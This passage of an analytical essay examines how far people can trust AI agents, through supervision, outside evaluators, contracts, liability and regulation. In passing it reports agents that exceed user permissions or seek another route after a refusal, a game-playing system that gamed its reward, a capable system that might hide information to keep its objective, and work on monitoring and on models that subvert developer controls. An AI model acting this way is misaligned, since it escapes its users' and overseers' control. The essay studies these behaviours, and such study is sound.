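Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework in which an agent with a good reputation gets more freedom and less monitoring, while one with a poor reputation faces spending caps and mandatory oversight. An agent could build up a reputation by accepting only easy tasks, so they suggest separate credentials for particular skills instead of a single score. An agent with a thousand successful hotel bookings would then get no extra freedom with visa forms. Tomašev and colleagues do not test whether the framework would prevent more losses than simpler rules.

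Tomašev and colleagues propose that users who lack the skill or access to verify a result themselves turn to a specialised auditing agent, a certified human expert or a panel. The traveller could pay an immigration adviser $30 to read the visa form. If the adviser caught 90 percent of serious mistakes, the fee would be worthwhile for any agent with p between about 0.87 and 0.91. Below that range, the traveller should not use the agent for the form, and above it, the adviser costs more than the mistakes they would prevent.

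## Supervision by people and outside evaluators

A supervisor has standing authority over an AI agent and can approve its next step, interrupt it, correct it or stop it, whereas an immigration adviser who reads a finished visa form is only checking an output. A travel company might employ someone to watch its AI booking agents and halt a payment before it goes through. If this worked well, the supervisor would exercise much of the control the traveller lacks, on the traveller's behalf.

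With many AI agents, the user is the supervisor. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users must pursue their own goals while approving the agent's actions, judging whether those actions are safe and foreseeing their consequences. Someone who delegated a task to save effort may end up with the rather tedious task of supervising the agent.

### Why approval becomes a habit

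People tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. This gets worse as requests for approval pile up. After dozens of harmless ones, a user stops reading them closely, and this approval fatigue defeats the purpose of asking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Perplexity and Anthropic regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. Attackers might exploit it by flooding a user with requests.

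Anthropic tested how well people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands through a classifier that automatically blocks destructive or irreversible actions. The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands and the classifier caught 89 percent.

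| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, the testers refused only 5 percent, lower than their overall rate. Commands that look harmless to software may look harmless to people too, so a second reviewer can add less than expected.

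Fatigue seems to explain part of the result. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Still, the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for a product change. The experiment measured missed dangers but not false alarms, which matter to anyone who has to work with the classifier.

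Records of ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Since most commands are safe, even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they do consider some requests. However, people may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

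Many users avoid permission prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave them too little information to judge the request (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it can allow any code in the file to run.

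*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that people blocked less overreach by writing rules in advance than by approving each action. In the experiment, agents tried to do more than their users had asked. People who had to approve each action let through 40.3 percent of the overreaching actions they saw. In an initial sample of 94 participants, user-written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. Only 16 of those participants wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result was similar after the researchers recruited more people.

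Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that agents are built to look for another route when a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected to one tool, but not if they objected to what the agent was trying to do. The practitioners also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. A booking agent with permission to use a traveller's inbox could cancel an old hotel reservation without exceeding any limit the traveller had set.

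### What long use does to supervisors

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this also happens with AI agents, where "oversight degrades the overseer". A travel agent who spends two years approving an AI's itineraries may become worse at noticing an impossible connection.

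The paper also describes a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on users' approval. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading the details, training may reward confident summaries over good work. An agent could then become better at getting approval as its supervisors lose skill at judging its work. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older forms of automation, short studies of chatbots and users' own accounts. People who supervise agents could plausibly lose skill, but it is unknown how much they would lose or whether the whole loop occurs in practice.

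Supervisors may also miss the failures that matter most. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where agents had not done what their users expected, and sorted these failures into 23 categories. They also showed scenarios to 73 experienced users, who judged the more severe failures harder to notice. Users who had encountered a failure before thought it was easier to notice than those who had not. These are perceptions rather than detection rates, but they suggest that users are least prepared for the first serious failure they encounter.

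### The case for keeping a supervisor

A weak supervisor can still be worth having. Suppose a booking agent succeeds on 90 percent of trips, a bad trip costs $360, and a tired reviewer catches 13.6 percent of the bad ones. Review then saves an average of about $4.90 per trip (0.10 × 0.136 × 360), roughly the cost of a $5 review. If the reviewer caught only 5 percent of bad trips, the rate in the long sessions, review would save only $1.80 per trip.

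People may also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

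Part of this increase would occur even if nobody became more vigilant, because a user who approves every step can say no at the prompt and has little reason to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to have been happy with the agent from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 percent). Much of what these supervisors contribute seems to be information about what they want, which no classifier could supply. The traveller, for example, might stop a search to mention that their mother is coming too.

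Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, review related actions in batches, take breaks and regularly do the work without AI. Employers can plant known errors to check whether supervisors still catch them, and can avoid assigning supervisors who benefit when the output is approved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring supervisors in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. They list these measures but do not test them together.

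A supervisor can satisfy a rule that only requires approval without understanding what they approve. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) therefore wants the agent to tell the supervisor, for each important choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. A booking agent might report that it picked one hotel because the cheaper one had no lift, and that it would otherwise have picked the cheaper one. The agent could make this up, but the traveller can check whether the cheaper hotel has a lift, or remove that requirement and see whether the choice changes. Lumbroso's examples come mostly from his own projects, and he presents them as illustrations.

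### Handlers and insiders

Under some proposals, the supervisor no longer approves each step and takes on a different role. Wood suggests that people who use autonomous and opaque AI systems in medicine or war should see themselves as being like dog handlers. A handler cannot read the dog's mind or approve every movement. They need to know what the dog does well, where it is unreliable and when not to send it in, and they remain responsible for what happens.

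Wood bases this on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people's ideas of trust fall into two groups. Performance trust concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. The two can conflict. For example, a targeting system designed to hold back when civilians are near may score worse on performance because it strikes less often. A handler has to know which kind of trust a mission calls for, and a single trust score would not distinguish the two.

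The proposal is closer to willingness to depend than step-by-step approval is, because a handler lets the animal work out of reach. Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect and offers it as a starting point toward people and systems working as collaborators. One difference that seems especially important for supervision is that a handler works with the same dog for years, whereas the model behind an agent can change overnight. Naming a responsible person also doesn't enable that person to notice a failure. If a tester misses 86 percent of dangerous commands, making the tester answerable for all of them mostly determines who is blamed for the ones missed.

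Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026). He said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

People can supervise an AI agent much as a company supervises its employees, by limiting its access and keeping the power to stop it. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require a view about the model's motives, just as companies limit what their accountants can do without assuming that most of them steal. But employees usually work at a speed their colleagues can follow, and AI agents may not. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who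 review them, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails. Limits on access are probably more useful than the power to stop an agent, because they don't depend on how quickly a person reacts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Neither a handler nor an employer can see how the provider trained the model. In autumn 2026, two providers began letting outside evaluators look. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that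 the team's six members have company equipment and workspace.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

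The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest published terms. Apollo's terms come from its own statements, including *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's come from *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks |
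| Publication | METR publishes its results and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

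OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, although it and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the restrictions may leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against users. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily.

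The right to publish is also less useful when the developer can redact the evidence. In November, METR reported how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing.

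Anthropic's earlier agreement with METR gave it more power than the later terms did, letting it veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact anything in it. Anthropic used that power less than it did under the later terms, and redacted nothing. But the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so there was probably less to hide. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that it cannot repeat, and readers have to take more of its conclusions on its word.

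In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is only one partial disagreement, but it is better evidence of METR's independence than a statement of principles.

### The evaluator as a new trustee

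Supervision can remove the need for trust in a particular action, such as a payment that someone competent reviews, but the traveller then depends on the reviewer, whom they usually cannot watch or direct. Replacing human approval with Anthropic's classifier similarly makes the user more dependent on the provider that built both the agent and the check.

Trusting a supervisor instead of the AI system may still be a good exchange. A human reviewer or an evaluating organisation can have obligations and a reputation, so even philosophers who deny that anyone can trust an AI system would accept that people can trust its supervisor. Unlike a supervisor, an evaluator such as METR has the role of examining and reporting, which makes it an adviser in Coleman's terms and not a guarantor. If METR reports that a model is safe, readers may have better grounds for depending on the model without controlling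 it.

How much an adviser's clean report is worth depends on what the adviser could have found and published. Suppose that one provider in five has a serious hidden fault, and that evaluators never report a fault that isn't there. If d is the chance that an existing fault reaches the public, the chance that a provider with a clean report has one is

0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8)

| Evaluator | d | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
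|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | – | 20% |
| Finds 80% of faults and can publish all of them | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| Finds 80% of faults but can publish only half | 0.40 | 13.0% |
| Finds 30% because of limited access, and can publish all | 0.30 | 14.9% |

Restricting access or publication therefore wastes much of a skilled evaluator's work, and readers who don't know about the restriction will be too confident. The right to disclose these restrictions is so valuable because readers can then know which row they are in, even though disclosure doesn't uncover any more faults.

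Independence matters too, because a reluctant evaluator also lowers d. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to supervisors embedded in banks, because a bank cannot send its regulator away.

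In its favour, METR is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove, although companies give it free access to their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic after Gyges wrote, which somewhat weakens the charge of deference but doesn't affect the point about authority. An evaluator may hesitate to publish a finding if the company could dismiss the evaluator for it. Laws requiring companies to admit auditors could change that.

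Readers can also depend less on any one evaluator if others can test its reasoning. Lumbroso observes that in a chain of supervisors, each tends to learn what the next one up will approve, and the errors add up. If outsiders can check a reason, people don't have to take it on trust at every link. Redaction hides such reasons from the public, but someone else can sometimes still examine them. The unredacted version of Transluce's findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of management but not really an outsider. It would be a stronger test to have two evaluators examine the same evidence separately, or to hide a known fault and see whether they find it.

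This helps the traveller only a little, because the assessments at both companies concern misaligned models, weak safeguards and AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator could do that work well without asking why a booking agent ranked one hotel above another.

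## Contracts, liability and regulation

Contracts and liability rules determine what a provider owes its users and who pays when something goes wrong. For example, a traveller whose AI agent ranked hotels by commission may have a claim against the provider, or may hope that the bank will refund the payment. Regulation adds duties that companies must meet whether or not customers ask for them.

### What a contract can do

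A contract records what the trustee promised, which makes it easier to tell a breach from a disappointment. If the provider promised to list hotels by price but listed them by commission, the traveller does not have to prove that the provider meant harm. Legal remedies include cancelling the deal or claiming compensation. In Coleman's terms, compensation lowers L, the loss from a bad outcome. The prospect of having to pay may also raise p, the chance of a good outcome, by giving the provider a reason to keep its promise.

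The protection depends on how well it can be enforced. Suppose a provider promises to refund the $360 that a bad trip costs, but a claim takes $50 worth of the traveller's time and succeeds half the time. The claim is worth 0.5 × 360 − 50 = $130, so the expected loss from a bad trip falls to $230. The agent then needs to succeed on more than 85 percent of trips to be worth using, instead of 90 percent. If the loss were only $60, claiming would cost more than it brought in (0.5 × 60 − 50 = −$20), so the promise would be worth nothing to the traveller. A provider that overcharges many people by a small amount therefore faces little risk of a claim from any one of them.

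### Why contracts and AI objectives are incomplete

No contract covers everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. They argue that the objectives developers give AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around collecting points without finishing the race.

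The table applies their main reasons to the booking case.

| Why something is missing | Contract with a human travel agent | Objective for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | No clause about an airport strike | Training never covered strikes |
| Spelling it out costs too much | The client doesn't list every preference | Developers don't encode every preference |
| Nobody can verify or express it | A court can't judge whether a hotel is "charming" | Developers don't know how to reward "charming" |
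| Better information will come later | The parties plan to renegotiate | Developers plan to revise the objective |
| Someone gains from the gap | The agent keeps quiet about building work next door | A capable system might hide information that would lead people to change its objective |

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase later appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with the same objective and no penalty for breakage would knock the vase over.

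They conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on norms outside the stated objective. Programming in a fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the right answer depends on context. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, breaking the vase doesn't matter, unless perhaps it is sacred.

AI systems have improved a lot at this since 2018. A current agent can usually work out that a traveller wants a hotel in the same city as the conference. But agents can also fill gaps badly. Those tested by Priyanshu and colleagues seemed to interpret "cheapest" according to the user's wealth. The worker in the example also faces the consequences if she misjudges what the contract implies, while an AI agent may know the norm just as well but have nothing to lose.

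A more detailed contract is not always better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from economics that when only some of a job is easy to measure, paying for that part can lead to worse work. Paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, and paying mechanics for completed repairs can lead them to recommend unnecessary ones. Similarly, a provider that had to pay compensation whenever its agent missed the lowest fare might build an agent that books flights that leave at dawn and make two stops.

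### What providers' terms promise

Most users accept an AI provider's standard terms without negotiating, and those terms mostly protect the company. The table compares Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective from October 2025, with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective from January 2026. OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
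|---|---|---|
| Quality | "As is", with no warranties | "As is", with no warranties |
| Checking | Users should not rely on outputs or actions without confirming their accuracy | Users must evaluate output before using or sharing it |
| Most the company will pay | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or twelve months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Claims by outsiders | The user covers Anthropic's losses | Only businesses and organisations cover OpenAI's losses |
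| Changes | Anthropic can change the service without notice | OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm users |

All of these limits apply only as far as local law allows. For someone paying $20 a month, Anthropic would pay at most $120 and OpenAI at most $240, so neither would fully cover a $360 loss. These amounts are maximums, and a user could receive less. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for all kinds of damages before they set the maximum, and they make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever Claude does on the user's behalf.

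The clauses on checking are hard to follow exactly. A traveller would have to verify an itinerary that isn't worth checking and a visa form they don't know enough to judge. In practice, these clauses mainly establish that a user who didn't check can't blame the company.

OpenAI's terms also require arbitration (a private hearing instead of a court case) and bar class actions, in which many people sue together. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and anyone can still bring an individual claim in small claims court. But class actions are one of the few ways to recover losses that are too small for anyone to pursue alone. If an agent overcharged 10,000 travellers by $40 each, they would lose $400,000 in total, but recovering $40 would not be worth $50 of any traveller's time.

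OpenAI publicly promised that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, but the January terms do not include that promise. A false public promise could still break consumer protection law, but an individual user might find it hard to enforce the promise as part of the contract. Businesses that sell through ChatGPT don't get much more protection, since OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap the company's total liability at $1,000.

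Companies have some good reasons for such terms. A general-purpose assistant might help with a dinner menu and a million-dollar contract on the same afternoon, and a $20 subscription cannot cover the losses from mistakes in both. Anthropic says in its terms that it would not offer the service without these limits. But these reasons justify a cap on liability better than they justify refusing any warranty. The provider also knows far more than its users about how often its system fails, so the terms leave the risk with the people least able to estimate it.

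### Moving the loss to someone else

Liability and insurance can both move a loss away from the person who suffers it, but they give the provider different incentives. If an agent fails on 12 percent of trips and each failure costs $360, the average loss is $43.20 a trip. If the provider had to pay for this, lowering the failure rate to 5 percent would save it $25.20 a trip, so it would have a reason to make the improvement if doing so cost less than that. If travellers bear the loss, the provider benefits only if they notice the improvement and reward it.

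Insurance at a fair price would also cost the traveller $43.20 a trip, so the traveller would still lose $8 on average (0.88 × 40 − 43.20), the same as without insurance. Insurance does not make a bad agent worth using, though it may be worth paying for because it replaces an occasional large loss with a regular small one.

An insurer can still help if it knows more than the traveller about an agent's reliability. A fair premium would be $7.20 for an agent that succeeds on 98 percent of trips and $72 for one that succeeds on 80 percent, so a traveller could tell the two apart by their premiums. The insurer would then be both guarantor and adviser, and would lose money if its advice were wrong. A provider's own money-back guarantee could also indicate reliability, because it would cost a careless provider ten times as much as a careful one. However, a fully insured traveller has no financial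 reason to spend $5 on a check that might prevent the loss.

In autumn 2026, several American banks warned that they might not cover losses caused by customers' AI agents, although many people probably assume that their bank provides some insurance. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The bank also blocks outside agents from customer accounts when it detects them, according to Hong's *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026). In November, Wells Fargo told customers that they were responsible for what their agents did with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) describes similar warnings from other major banks.

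US rules limit what customers can lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, but they generally don't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer had given access to the person who made it. It is less clear how this applies to payments made by software that exceeds its instructions. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect such payments to test the limits of consumer protection law.

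A bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) explains. If the traveller set a limit of $200 and the agent spent $336, the bank sees only a valid payment of $336. A shared record of the customer's permission would help, and Hong reports that Meta and the company Sierra are developing a standard for how agents identify themselves and obtain permission. Another approach is to limit what the agent can do. The German bank Scalable Capital lets AI assistants place trades, but users must approve each one, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

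### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes effect on 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless, and it counts software and AI as products. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, according to ActuIA. A travel company could therefore be liable for an agent built on someone else's model. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms.

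The Directive also helps victims when it is hard to prove what went wrong inside a complex system. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. According to EUbusiness, if a product is made outside the EU, there must be a company inside the EU from which victims can claim.

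The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) covers injury, psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. If a defect led the booking agent to ignore a traveller's severe nut allergy and they ended up in hospital, they could claim compensation. They could probably also claim if the agent deleted their family photos while tidying the inbox. But if it booked the wrong week and wasted $360, they would need another legal basis, such as breach of contract. The Directive leaves national laws on such claims in place.

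Implementation has been slow. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the Directive into national law. Twelve other countries had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. People generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law for a while.

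The EU's new product liability rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the previous rules. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Since providers often replace the model behind an AI agent, many existing agents could soon fall under the Directive. In most EU countries, manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Courts may have to decide how this defence applies to behaviour that a developer's tests failed to reveal.

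The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before any product was on sale. Members of the European Parliament are divided. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who rejects the charge that liability harms innovation, arguing that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in a house.

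### Regulation for people who cannot bargain

A contract protects only people who have one and can influence its terms. A traveller who dislikes a provider's terms can refuse them, but rival providers may offer much the same. A health insurer's customer whose premiums depend on an AI system's score has no contract with the system's developer. Regulation can protect such people by setting minimum standards and by requiring companies to disclose information that no individual could demand.

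The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. An assistant that steered people in financial distress towards payday lenders might break the ban on exploitation if the harm were serious enough. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

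For high-risk uses such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, the Act requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stay alert to automation bias. These duties were to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI built into regulated products, the date is now August 2028. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. A travel-booking agent would not normally count as high-risk, so its users benefit mainly from this disclosure rule and the Act's bans.

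The Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

American rules concentrate on the largest developers and the most severe risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia,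 OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted.

| Rule | Main requirements | Date | Truster's weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Competent people supervise high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Cannot supervise or correct the system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can inspect, restrict and fine | August 2026 | Cannot see inside the company or penalise it |
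| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 | Does not know what the company knows |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | Learns of failures late or never |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Law in force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Cannot verify the company's claims |
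| White House Accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | Cannot verify the company's claims |

A company can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator, but not an audit that Illinois law requires. The voluntary White House commitments could start at least a year before the Illinois audits, but a company that breaks one mainly risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

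The penalties also differ enormously. A first violation of New York's law costs at most $1 million, which a company with OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue of $35 billion takes in every 15 minutes or so. A fine of 3% of that revenue would be about $1.05 billion. Bashir and colleagues found that safe provision is stable only when the penalty for being unsafe exceeds the cost of safety, and the smaller fine is probably less than the cost of a serious safety programme. It may still have some effect, since a reported incident can also drive away customers or attract lawsuits.

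These American measures would do little about a biased list of hotels. For ordinary losses, users still depend mostly on consumer law, their contracts and their own checks.

### Whether formal safeguards crowd out trust

Some researchers object that rules and contracts can damage the goodwill that makes people behave well without them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Falk and Kosfeld tested this with pairs of people in a laboratory. One person, the worker, had 120 points and chose how many to give up. The other, the employer, received two points for each one the worker gave up. Before the worker chose, the employer could either leave the choice free or require a minimum, which differed across three versions of the game.

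| Minimum the employer could require | Average given when free | Average given when the employer required the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The two lower minimums left employers worse off, although a minimum should always help if workers are purely selfish and would give nothing without one. Most workers who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust or a limit on their freedom. The highest minimum helped employers because it raised what selfish workers gave by more than the others cut back. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment several times and again found that control reduced some people's effort, but usually not by enough to make control a bad choice.

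Malhotra and Murnighan (2002), in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust*, ran two laboratory experiments using trust games in which some people could use binding contracts and others only non-binding ones. When a partner cooperated under a binding contract, people tended to credit the contract. Trust dropped sharply once the experimenters removed the binding contracts. Non-binding contracts allowed a good deal of cooperation and helped people build trust, apparently because a partner who kept a non-binding promise had chosen to do so.

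The loss of goodwill that Falk and Kosfeld found applies mainly to the people who build and run an AI booking agent, rather than to the agent itself. Even among them the effect may be small, because competition and revenue already influence a provider more than its feelings about customers do. If it does occur, weak rules could be worse than strict rules or none, as the lowest required minimum was in the experiment.

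Malhotra and Murnighan's result applies more easily to AI systems, because it concerns what the truster can infer. When the law requires a provider to behave well, a user who sees it do so learns little about how it will behave where it has no such obligation. One remedy is to look at what the provider does voluntarily, such as offering refunds that the law doesn't require.

### Four partnerships and their contracts

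Outside the laboratory, contracts do more than prevent cheating. Klein Woolthuis and colleagues followed four Dutch innovation projects from start to finish, choosing one for each combination of high or low trust and a detailed or limited contract. They used project records and three interviews with each consultant involved.

| Project | Trust | Contract | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet-food ingredient | Low | Detailed | The stronger partner left half a year early |
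| Biological wrapping material | High | Letter of intent and project plan | Finished on time and under budget |
| Packaging machine | Low | Standard supply agreement | The partners separated after two years |
| New drug | High | Detailed, followed by a joint venture | Four patent applications and a production plan |

The drug project suggests that contracts do not simply replace trust. The two companies had talked informally for ten years and chose each other partly because they got on well, yet they spent ten months negotiating an extensive contract. They wanted a record of who would do what in a complex project, and a plan for outside events such as an accidental leak of secrets. Signing it also showed commitment, and the partners called the relationship an "engagement". Klein Woolthuis and colleagues think that the earlier trust made the contract possible, because it let the partners discuss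 awkward subjects, such as ending the project, without causing offence.

In the pet-food project, the contract did not protect the party that needed it most. The food company depended on its partner's technical skill, doubted its commitment and insisted on detailed obligations. The partner skipped meetings, lost interest and ignored reminders of its legal duties. The contract was clear enough, but the food company was unable or unwilling to enforce it. Klein Woolthuis and colleagues conclude that threats of legal action are least credible when they come from the more dependent side.

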